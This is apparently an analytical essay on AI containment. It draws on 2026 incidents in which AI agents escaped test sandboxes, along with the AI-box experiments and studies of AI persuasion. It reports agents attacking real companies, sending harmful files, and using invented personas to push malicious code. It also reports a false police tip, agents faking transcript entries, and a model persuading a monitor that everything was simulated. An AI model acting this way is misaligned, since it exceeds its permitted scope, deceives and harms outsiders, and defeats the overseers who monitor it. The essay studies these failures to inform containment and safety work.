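| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the 17 came from one sustained effort. Mythos 5 proposed malicious code for a real open-source project and used several invented people to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also sent harmful files to real people and left public messages inviting other agents on the same challenge to reuse its accounts. Later agents found the messages and reused the accounts. Because one run could influence the next, 9 in 43 is not a reliable estimate of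 how often Mythos 5 would behave this way without that influence.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped every run within about an hour. They found no resulting harm outside the test, but this was more because of people's actions than the test set-up. The maintainer rejected the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of a file opened it only inside a sandbox. AISI said harm was narrowly avoided in several cases.

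### Ordinary work on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes cases in which Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on someone else's server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that the owner had put behind a fee or an access token, or got around limits on the tool it uses to open web pages. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the effects minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the cybersecurity incidents.

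In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to the police while inventing and carrying out example tasks for randomly chosen web pages. One page described an unsolved homicide and included a police form for tips from the public. The model wrote in the form that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions banned logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not mention forms.

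The Philadelphia police department's system flagged the fake murder tip from Anthropic's AI model as spam, and no detective followed it up. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) describes how the police criticised the company for taking two months to report the incident. Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

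These cases are minor, but they weaken Anthropic's September assessment that behaviour like that in the summer's incidents was unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack. *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), from the Korean developers' forum PyTorchKR, points out that the cases Anthropic detailed a month later came from web searches, scientific analysis, form-filling and data collection. Most of them fit a pattern Anthropic calls persistence, in which a model that cannot finish a task as given works around the obstacle instead of stopping. The July incidents followed a similar pattern but did far more harm.

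### Faulty set-up or misaligned models?

Anthropic changed its explanation of its incidents. In July it judged them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", the harness being the software around a model. The models had been told they had no internet access, and cybersecurity exercises often include realistic companies, so a realistic target was not proof that the company was real. They then followed the exercise's instructions. Anthropic thought that clearly stating which systems the models were allowed to attack would probably have prevented the incidents.

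By September the company had run experiments and withdrawn the claim. It said it had been a mistake to rely so heavily in July on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Early in its run, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then concluded again that everything was simulated, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.

Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in that transcript and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model mentioned possible harm more often but kept attacking at much the same rate, and it stopped only when given unambiguous proof. Separate copies of the model, shown the same computer output without the rest of the transcript, were much more likely to think it came from a real system. When asked about possible harm, Mythos 5 admitted more if researchers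 said that no outsider would see the answer. Anthropic concluded that the model showed *biased reasoning*, interpreting evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue the task, and *recklessness*, continuing even when this could hurt someone.

Opus 4.7 fits the first explanation better. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was taking part in the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. Better instructions might well have protected that company's records. For Mythos 5, the evidence suggests that anything short of proof would have made little difference. It is less clear which explanation fits the internal research model. In July, Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that the model had stopped by itself, but it carried on in most of the re-runs.

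OpenAI's agents have less of an excuse, because their instructions allowed them to exploit only one intended flaw in each task. Wijk and colleagues found that agents knew the attack on Hugging Face was out of scope and unethical. One agent wrote that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused. Another then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in.

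Some agents declined to take part. One looked at the board, called the activity "clearly unethical" and left it alone, and a few took steps to stop others from copying private data. They had the same kind of task as the agents that took part and could read the same messages, so the set-up did not force any agent to join in. Their refusals did not protect Hugging Face, because hundreds of other agents continued.

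The best evidence for blaming the set-up comes from a test OpenAI built afterwards to measure how readily a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym tasks. Using the harness and standing instructions of the ordinary ChatGPT product could reduce this tendency more than 100-fold. But this also means that the safe behaviour depended on the harness and instructions, and a hundredfold reduction is less comforting when there are so many agents. As a rough illustration, one hundredth of 700 attackers is seven, and a single agent found the Hugging Face logins and shared them.

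Nearly every case also involved impossible tasks. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that the intended method cannot work on 30% to 40% of the targets. At AISI, an error in the instructions sometimes led agents to conclude that no permitted solution existed. OpenAI says its agents rarely gave up, even when a task seemed hopeless, and that they took greater risks as they spent more effort on it. But AISI also saw unsanctioned actions in runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the challenge properly. AISI's instructions named the networks the agents could attack and some systems they could not, but did not explain what the open internet was for.

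The two explanations also overlap, because flaws in a training set-up can produce a misaligned model. OpenAI found that cheating and unauthorised communication increased over a training run that contributed to its internal model, and that training had rewarded some of the cheating. Anthropic looked for a similar cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and did not find one. Its training records did not show the behaviour becoming more common during training.

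The evidence supports both explanations, to different degrees. An open connection explains how Anthropic's models reached real companies, but not why Mythos 5 continued despite so many signs that it was doing damage. Anthropic is probably right that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. OpenAI's case is harder for supporters of boxing, because the designers had closed nearly everything and left open only the service that made the agents useful. In AISI's case, only the models' own restraint was supposed to stop the agents from reaching outsiders, and it was enough in most runs.

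### Limits of the investigations

Anthropic simulated the situation Mythos 5 had faced and tested both Mythos 5 and newer models in it. Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after writing that their surroundings were simulated, which this time was true. They might therefore be less willing to harm real people than the 30% suggests, or they too might have learned to call an awkward situation a simulation.

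The same doubt affects the AISI case. On 23 October Anthropic published a closer study, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), alongside a separate report from AISI. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) summarises the finding as severe overreach and dishonesty. Both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, but *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026) reports that they disagree about why newer models behaved better. Training may have improved the newer models, or the models may have recognised that they were being tested, which would make their better scores weaker evidence of improvement.

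A model's written reasoning can also mislead the software that monitors it. When Anthropic ran several monitors over the old transcripts, its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, and the classifiers that protect one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents from July's report. But a monitor designed to review transcripts afterwards missed the Mythos 5 attack because it accepted the model's insistence that everything was simulated.

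Outside reviewers Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI but could not question the internal model that had led the attack. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading. That model had accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. The reviewers caught it making errors and adopting the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information from their report, and removed some context about how the internal model was trained.

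The preserved transcripts, which Singh and colleagues count as part of a sandbox, were not entirely reliable either. Agents that expected a grader to read their records had looked for ways to falsify them, and about 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries. All the fakes the reviewers found were small, obvious trial attempts, but better ones would have been harder to find.

Anthropic has agreed to give METR broader access to investigate its four incidents. The investigation is to last at least eight weeks and include transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Staff will be permitted to share confidential information. METR had less access for an earlier, narrower review of Anthropic's claim that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July 2026. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua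 and Barnes (2026) relied entirely on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training.

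## How much usefulness survives when access is limited, and at what cost?

OpenAI's agents got out of their sandbox through a service the company had left open so the agents could install software. Without that service, the sandbox would have been tighter, but the agents could not have done some of the work OpenAI wanted to test. Operators can choose from several arrangements between complete isolation and an ordinary internet connection, which differ in what a model can do and how much work they make for people.

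### Degrees of access

| Arrangement | Work that remains possible | Path that stays open | Who maintains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored copy | Research on settled facts, programming with software already in the copy | The copy, on its way in | Staff who choose, check and refresh the copy |
| One-way link into the box | Diagnosis and forecasting from live readings | A constant stream of incoming data | Staff who decide what to send |
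| Allowlist | Tasks that need a few known services | Requests to those services, and whatever the services can reach | The operators and the owner of every listed service |
| Supervised live reading | Research on current events | Requests to any website, until someone stops the run | A monitoring team on call |
| Full access | Buying, booking, publishing, sending messages | Nearly everything | Mostly the user |

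All five also keep the screen on which people read the answers.

A one-way link, or *data diode*, is typically an optical fibre with a light source at one end and a sensor at the other. The sensor end has nothing that can shine light back, so data cannot return along the fibre, whatever software is running in the box. The plant could use one to send furnace temperatures into the locked room every second, giving a model the steady supply of information that a stored copy lacks. But the sender gets no confirmation that the data arrived, so it has to send everything more than once or accept gaps. The model also can't send requests out, so it has to work without any data that nobody thought to send, such as last year's invoices.

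An allowlist lets the model send requests to approved destinations, and those requests carry information out. Even a short allowlist can be unsafe, as OpenAI's was with a single entry. Supervised live reading lets the model open any page on the web and relies on a monitor to notice when it does more than read. Reading is hard to separate from acting because many web pages contain forms. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent its false tip to the Philadelphia police through a form on a page it had opened.

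### Does a stored copy escape the dilemma?

A stored copy seems to offer the best trade-off of the five options. The model's searches stay inside the locked room, so they can't carry anything out, and the copy can be enormous. *CMASS* (Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used ClimbMix, a collection of 553 million documents that Nvidia put together for training language models. The search index for ClimbMix takes up 559 gigabytes, which fits on one drive. Carrying that much data into the room once a day would average about 52 megabits per second, as fast as many home internet connections.

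Researchers use fixed document collections mainly to make tests fair, because live search results keep changing. To build *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) started with the 1,266 questions in BrowseComp, a demanding test of web browsing. They gave an AI model each question and its answer and told it to find web pages that supported the answer. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking the pages and looking for better ones. The researchers combined the supporting pages for the 830 questions that passed with others that looked relevant but did not help, for a total of 100,195 documents.

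GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions with a traditional keyword search and 70.1% with a newer search tool that matches text by meaning. GPT-4.1 answered only 35.4% with the newer tool, but 93.5% when the researchers gave it the right documents. GPT-4.1's main difficulty was therefore finding the documents, since the collection nearly always held enough to answer the question.

Search has improved since then. In *CORE*, Vuong, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 a tool that searches long passages but returns only the most relevant snippet of each. They tested it on the same collection and on two much larger ones not built around the questions.

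| Stored collection | Number of questions | GPT-5.4's score |
|---|---|---|
| 100,195 web documents gathered for the questions | 830 | 94.9% |
| 6 million Wikipedia articles | 232 | 51.3% |
| 553 million ClimbMix documents | 57 | 68.4% |

The questions differ from row to row, so the table does not isolate the effect of size. Even so, the top score is a poor guide to what a stored copy can usually do, because the people who filled that collection knew every question and answer in advance. Engineers with cracked castings lack that knowledge, and they would hardly need the model if they already knew which documents held the answer.

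The work by Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues is closer to the engineers' position. They searched ClimbMix for evidence to support the 830 BrowseComp-Plus questions and kept only 80, altering 43 of those, for instance by dropping a clue they could not confirm in the collection. Some of the other 750 may have been answerable, because the checks required evidence for every clue and the search tool could miss documents that were there. On the 80 questions, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 52.5% from memory and 85.0% with the collection. A general-purpose copy can therefore be very useful even when nobody has tailored it to the task.

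*LiveBrowseComp* reports a score of 72.1% for GPT-5.4 on BrowseComp with live search, well below its 94.9% on the fixed collection. These scores are hard to compare because the two tests used different search software and the fixed collection was guaranteed to contain the evidence. For questions like these about settled facts, a good copy of the web may be as useful as live access, or nearly so.

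Even with live search, GPT-5.4 scored only 43.2% on questions that depended on information from the previous 90 days. Checkers had removed any question that older pages could answer, so a copy made three months earlier would lack at least one fact needed for each question. The model might even do worse with such a copy than with none, as other models did when the key documents were missing.

Operators can refresh the copy, but then they have to decide what to add. If they add whatever the model reports as missing, the model can use those reports to request outside data, and the copy starts to work like a slow internet connection. Replacing the whole copy on a fixed schedule avoids this, but operators then have to check all of the new copy each time for errors and hidden instructions.

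Gaps in a copy of outside data can be dangerous as well as inconvenient. The trouble at OpenAI began when agents could not reach the data their tasks required, and Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that every task is solvable before they run it. Checking this can take a lot of work. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues, for example, had several AI agents search for missing evidence and rival answers for each question they kept, before a person reviewed the result.

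A stored copy of outside data doesn't let a model act, however recent the copy is. The model can plan a journey from a stored timetable but can't buy the ticket, and it can write a program from a saved manual but can't test whether the supplier's database will accept it. People can take the last step themselves, as Alice does in Yudkowsky and Soares's example. Using a stored copy removes the risk posed by the model's requests, but its answers can still cause harm.

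### Isolated networks in practice

Governments have run networks with no internet connection for decades, mostly to protect secrets. In May 2024, Microsoft installed GPT-4 on one such network, a cloud for US intelligence agencies. The company described the model as static, meaning it could read the files analysts gave it but did not learn from them, which would keep secrets out of the model.

Staff still have to bring new documents, software fixes and newer models into an isolated network. They typically scan the files and carry them in on an approved drive or disc, or they send the files over a one-way link. Both methods take time, so isolated networks often run older software than connected ones and go longer without fixes for known flaws. Each delivery can also let in something harmful. Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant even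 though the computers controlling them were not on the internet.

These networks show that a capable model can do valuable work offline, since much of an analyst's job is reading documents already on the network. They are weaker evidence about containing a misaligned system, because their designers wanted to keep secrets in and intruders out, and expected readers to act on the output.

### What developers closed in 2026

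Anthropic started tightening access before its July incidents came to light. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) dates the effort to early April, when the company decided its exposure was growing faster than its defences. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, rotated some researchers out of training work, and paused most new product features. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its old job, and most had returned by early summer. One result was that the company's computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default, so someone has to choose to open each connection.

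This work did not cover evaluations, especially those run by outside firms, where the July incidents happened. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day it began reviewing its transcripts. Under the rules it later gave testers, cybersecurity tests have no internet access by default. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the tester must first determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that exceeds its limits. Testers should also have the model try to escape before the real test begins, ideally inside a second sandbox. They should phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") because a claim that there is no internet may turn out to be false.

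Even in this arrangement, the test environment has an allowlist with one entry, the model's own *API* (the interface through which other software uses the model). This kind of sandbox therefore encloses the model's tools, while the model itself runs elsewhere.

In October, Anthropic extended the restriction well beyond cybersecurity by suspending live web access for internal evaluations, as Southern reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). Evaluators studying how Claude does research now have to use stored or simulated websites, which are imperfect copies of the live web.

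OpenAI stopped more abruptly. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), after the Hugging Face break-in the company paused any frontier-model runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided case by case what else could resume. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August.

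Besides the break-in, another reason was early evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety policy. For models at that level, OpenAI introduced isolated testing environments and restricted access to networks and tools.

Both companies also added monitors that work while a model is running. At OpenAI, detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more thorough AI investigators. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the run if they cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. An hour can be too long, since Mythos 5's malicious package reached real systems in about that time. If Anthropic's classifier recognises an attempt to escape, it blocks the action before it runs,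 ends the task and alerts a person.

### What the restrictions cost

OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model as it runs adds about 20% to the compute needed to run it. The figure varies widely between jobs and applies only to the use being monitored, not to all of OpenAI's computing. OpenAI will not bill customers for the monitoring, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

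Delay and labour are harder to measure. Part of OpenAI's training stopped for two weeks, about 4% of a year, but the rest continued, and some of the stopped work took longer to resume. If Anthropic's 150 engineers each spent two months on their new work, they spent 25 person-years in total. Much of this effort also protected the company against outside attackers, so not all of it should be counted as effort to contain AI.

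Failures cost money too. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) cites experts who estimate the computing bill for investigating the Hugging Face break-in at between $4 million and $15 million, not counting the harm to Hugging Face. Running the monitor that OpenAI had left off might have cost much less.

### Will competition keep the boxes open?

In the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares give two replies to the idea that developers could keep AI in a box: "They won't", and "It wouldn't work if they did." The first reply is about incentives. They write that AI companies are making every effort to connect their models to the internet, that smaller firms attach each new model to every tool they can find, and that a company holding back would lose to a more reckless one.

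Developers reply that they can restrict access and still compete if they combine several safeguards. OpenAI lists monitoring, alignment (training a model to behave as intended) and security measures that limit what the model can access. The company expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models, and argues that its safeguards will then improve as the models do.

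Several layers of safeguards help less if they fail together. Suppose each of three safeguards misses one dangerous action in ten. If their failures are unrelated, all three miss only one in a thousand, but if whatever gets past one also gets past the others, they still miss one in ten. For example, Mythos 5's insistence that everything was simulated defeated both its own restraint and a monitor. Safeguards are more likely to fail together when AI models monitor other AI models, particularly if the models share training data.

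There is better evidence that alignment training adds protection of its own. Anthropic deliberately trained a model in 80 environments where it could cheat. In simulations modelled partly on the summer's incidents, that model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, misbehaved less. Containment was equally weak in each case, so the difference came from training.

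"They won't" has turned out to be too strong a claim about testing and training. Anthropic took engineers off its products months before it knew of any incident, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have given up time and access they could have used to build better models. Forlini reports that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety.

There is also plenty of evidence of the pressure that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests within days of the July outage, and it introduced most of its restrictions after its agents had broken into another company. Anthropic says that by spring it was producing training environments faster than its systems could vet them. It froze changes for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the environments. The Next Web reported that Anthropic saw no need to slow down when OpenAI announced its pause in August,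 but by the end of the month Anthropic had disclosed that it had also paused some training for several weeks.

The companies kept competing during these pauses. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) notes that both were slowing or staging some of their work, but that "neither is stopping." Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, describes them as competing to look attentive to safety without slowing so much that customers leave. A third company, Meta, had reported similar escapes in its own tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

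More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a letter asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier development if necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Companies would have less reason to ask for this if they could hold back alone without a disadvantage. For example, a rival that skipped OpenAI's monitoring could do the same work with a sixth less computing power. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee whom Nolan quotes, called the pauses a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions".

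It is too early to say whether layered safeguards can keep up with more capable models. The failures before August mostly involved a single layer, or a monitor that nobody had switched on, so they provide little evidence about how well several layers work together. Anthropic reviewed recent evaluations in its own sandboxes and found no case of a model breaking through the boundary, though models had exploited various set-up mistakes. The October suspension is less encouraging, because it means Anthropic could not yet rely on its monitoring when models used real websites.

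Competition matters most once a model is on sale. Anthropic's rules for testers do not apply to customers who use models with the normal safeguards, and those customers can still connect Claude to their email and the web. Cutting off that access would remove much of what customers pay for, whereas isolating a model during testing takes a developer some weeks and makes the test somewhat less realistic.

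## Can the people who read the answers act as the last barrier?

Even under the strictest containment, someone has to read the AI system's answers and decide what to do. If these gatekeepers could reliably refuse bad advice, they would make up for many weaknesses in the other safeguards. In 1993 Vinge argued that they could not reliably refuse bad advice from a mind that thinks fast enough.

Vinge asked his readers to imagine being imprisoned in a house, with limited data access to masters who think a million times more slowly. He wrote that over what the prisoner experiences as years, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free. At that ratio, the prisoner has almost two years to prepare the next page while a master spends one minute reading the last one.

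*Technological Singularity* (1993), a magazine version of Vinge's essay, has "a way to escape" instead of "helpful advice". The original wording makes a better argument, because the masters follow the advice on its merits and never have to decide to release anyone. Speed gives the prisoner more time to think but no new facts about the outside, and its advice has no effect until a master acts on it. However, masters who never act on any advice get nothing from their prisoner.

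Yudkowsky and Soares tell a story about Alice, who builds technology she doesn't fully understand on an AI's instructions. In the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It*, they write that people often misread it as a story about manipulation. They think a sufficiently smart AI could manipulate even a paranoid gatekeeper, but Alice carries out the AI's instructions whether or not it deceives her. Suppose the model at the casting plant gives the engineers a 60-step plan for a new kind of furnace. They could confirm that each step is safe to carry out and still not know what the finished furnace will do. Resolving never to release the model would not help them, because they can build the furnace without releasing it.

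A gatekeeper can fail by agreeing to something she had resolved to refuse, by carrying out a plan she can't evaluate, or by no longer checking plans that she could evaluate. Most of the public argument has been about the first of these, whether an AI could persuade its gatekeeper to let it out.

### The AI-box experiments

In March 2002 Yudkowsky played a boxed AI in a private text chat with Nathan Russell, and in July he did the same with David McFadzean. Both let him out, even though he had offered Russell $10 and McFadzean $20 to keep him in the box for a conversation of at least two hours.

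After the second game he wrote down rules for future players, which he said he had followed himself:

- The AI player may lie and use any argument, but may not offer real bribes or make real threats.
- The gatekeeper has to keep talking until the time is up, but may be illogical, drop out of character or simply keep refusing.
- The gatekeeper has to release the AI knowingly and voluntarily. A trick doesn't count.
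- Neither player may reveal what happened, apart from the result, unless both agree.

Some of these rules make escape harder for the AI in the game than it would be from a real box. Getting the gatekeeper to accept a blueprint for a dangerous machine, or to grant "input-only" internet access that can still send requests out, does not count as a win, although a real system could use either to escape. The game therefore leaves out Alice's problem.

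Other rules help the AI player. The AI player decides the result of any test the gatekeeper runs, so if the AI offers a cure for cancer, the gatekeeper can't reply that the cure killed the patients. The gatekeeper also can't consult friends or a committee. A real gatekeeper would want both independent test results and outside advice.

Yudkowsky later described three more games in *Shut up and do the impossible!*, played after people began offering him stakes in the thousands of dollars. He won the first, lost the next two and then stopped because he didn't like the person he turned into when he started to lose.

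Other people have repeated the experiment with mixed results. According to the Alignment Forum's entry on boxing, Justin Corwin played the AI in 26 games and won many but not all of them. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, from 2013, a player called Tuxedage reported winning once as the gatekeeper and once as the AI, under revised rules that stopped the gatekeeper from doing other things during the chat. He still called a win for the AI the exception. When a reader asked the gatekeeper who lost to him whether they stood by the decision to release the AI, they said, on reflection, that they did not. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, a software engineer who had thought losing was impossible describes giving in to a housemate after about four hours, with no money at stake.

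These games show that conversation alone can change a determined person's mind, but they don't provide a useful estimate of how often it would happen. Even if Yudkowsky's five opponents had been a random sample, three wins in five would be compatible with a true rate from about 15% to 95%.

The gatekeepers weren't a random sample, because Yudkowsky's policy was to play only people who favoured boxing and said they couldn't imagine how even a superhuman AI would persuade them. He thought the three who offered large stakes were mostly curious, and he beat only one of them. The risk of losing thousands of dollars, rather than $20, may also have given them more reason to hold out. Reports of later games are biased in a different way. A commenter on the housemate game had won as gatekeeper without reporting it, and suspected that others had also not reported wins that seemed predictable.

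Yudkowsky's secrecy rule has a reasonable purpose, which is to stop readers from deciding that one argument wouldn't have worked on them and concluding that no argument would. But without a transcript, outsiders can't rule out that the gatekeeper took a private bribe or gave in to draw attention to the dangers of AI. Someone who read the log of Tuxedage's win confirmed that the players had followed the rules, which removes part of the doubt about that game.

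Role-play is probably the most serious limitation, because every gatekeeper knew that releasing the AI would harm nobody. On the other hand, the AI players were only human, and the gatekeepers had to hold out for an evening rather than for years.

### How much models change opinions

Controlled trials avoid most of these problems, but they measure something milder. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people briefly debate either a person or GPT-4. Some opponents received personal data about the participant, and the topics varied in how strongly people felt about them. Setting aside ties, GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than a human opponent 64.4% of the time, which corresponds to 81.2% greater odds of higher agreement after the debate.

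Many readers took the trial as evidence that personal data makes a model more persuasive. In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues published an *Author Correction* after finding a calculation error. GPT-4 with personal data did better than GPT-4 without it, but the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.07).

A much larger study found that personal data has a real but small effect. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model for about nine minutes and rated it again. Giving models information about the participant added only 0.43 points to an average effect of 8.5. Telling the models to focus on facts and evidence worked better, producing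 an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction.

The models needed very little information about a person to be persuasive, which weakens the case for protecting gatekeepers by hiding their identities from the system.

The researchers also estimated that combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions had an effect of 15.9 points on average, and 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start. About 30% of the factual claims in those conversations were inaccurate, compared with 16% across all conditions. But telling one model to make up information did not make it more persuasive, so the errors may be a by-product of making so many claims.

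Unlike those two studies, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested models against skilled people who were trying hard to win. It used 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI systems moved opinions by about 13 points and beat every human group.

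| Human persuaders | Average change in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the coaching, 43 debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. This narrowed the gap, but their own improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

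The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed. Normally it replied within a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Under the limits, it also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. This gives some support to Vinge's worry about speed, although he imagined an AI that thinks a million times faster than people, and these models only wrote a few hundred times faster than their opponents.

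Participants were poor at detecting false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

Persuasion also changed how much real money people donated. After a conversation about Save the Children, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus. The AI raised donations by 21 pence over a neutral chat, and professional canvassers raised them by 7 pence. Five to ten months after the political conversations, however, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was undetectable.

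Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven leading models in two survey experiments with 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

### From an opinion to a broken rule

The survey trials can't be used to estimate how often a trained gatekeeper would give in. A participant loses nothing by moving a slider from 40 to 53, but a gatekeeper who breaks a rule may lose her job. She also knows in advance that the system may be misaligned, while nobody has warned the participants to distrust the other side. Most participants also have no settled rule about rail ownership or tax policy.

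Some differences make the gatekeeper more vulnerable. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cautions that persuasion worked best in long, information-dense conversations, which people may not choose to have outside an experiment. A gatekeeper has these conversations because reading the system's output is her job. She also has them every day, so an effect that would otherwise fade within months has little time to fade.

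An experiment with 120 people studied decisions more like hers. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) gave participants four tasks with an AI adviser: choosing between two job candidates, picking a business strategy, investing in one of three funds, and deciding which files a coding assistant could use. In two of the tasks, chosen at random, the adviser had a hidden goal, such as getting the weaker candidate hired or gaining access to the participant's entire home folder. Without any protection, participants in these tasks made the decision that served the hidden goal 65.4% of the time.

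The rate is high, but the researchers chose the model, Gemini 3 Flash, partly because Gemini models had been good at pursuing hidden goals in simulations. The participants also had no employer's rule to break and nothing of their own at risk, and some may have made the same choice without any pressure. The result shows how ordinary users treat an assistant they have no particular reason to suspect.

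Outside the laboratory, the open-source maintainer whom Claude Mythos 5 pressed during the UK tests rejected its malicious code. The maintainer had a narrow job, could inspect the code and had no need to accept it, all of which would help any gatekeeper.

Persuasion also depends on whether a model attempts it. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* reports that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused 15% to 20% of requests to argue for conspiracy theories or for undermining human control, while earlier models had refused almost none. These refusals make it harder for users to misuse a model, but they provide less protection against a misaligned model, which could try to persuade people without being asked.

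### When checking becomes routine

A gatekeeper who no longer reads carefully can let a harmful answer through without being persuaded. *Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking, can develop even in diligent, well-meaning people, because a machine's good record is a sensible reason to check less.

Suppose checking one piece of advice at the plant costs $200 of an engineer's time, and acting on bad advice costs $20,000. A check that catches every error is worth its cost only if the model is wrong more than 1% of the time. After 300 correct answers in a row, the engineers could be about 95% confident that the model's error rate is below 1%, so they could reasonably stop checking.

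That reasoning assumes that errors occur at random. A misaligned system could give 300 correct answers to get people to stop checking. The gatekeeper would then be relying on evidence the system had produced to win her trust. Rare errors are hard to guard against even in an honest system. If the model answers one question a week and is wrong 1 time in 100, an engineer sees a mistake about once every two years and gets very little practice at spotting one.

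In the experiment by Wachowiak and colleagues, people deferred to a machine even with the evidence in front of them. Participants in the hiring task had the job description and both candidates' profiles, yet AI advisers with a hidden goal often got them to choose the weaker candidate. Persuasion is difficult to separate from automation bias here because the advisers argued for a candidate as well as recommending one.

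Routine can also weaken people's response to warnings. OpenAI's staff let the run continue after the alert of 27 June without any agent persuading them to. They had an explanation for what they saw, and it didn't seem serious enough to interrupt the work.

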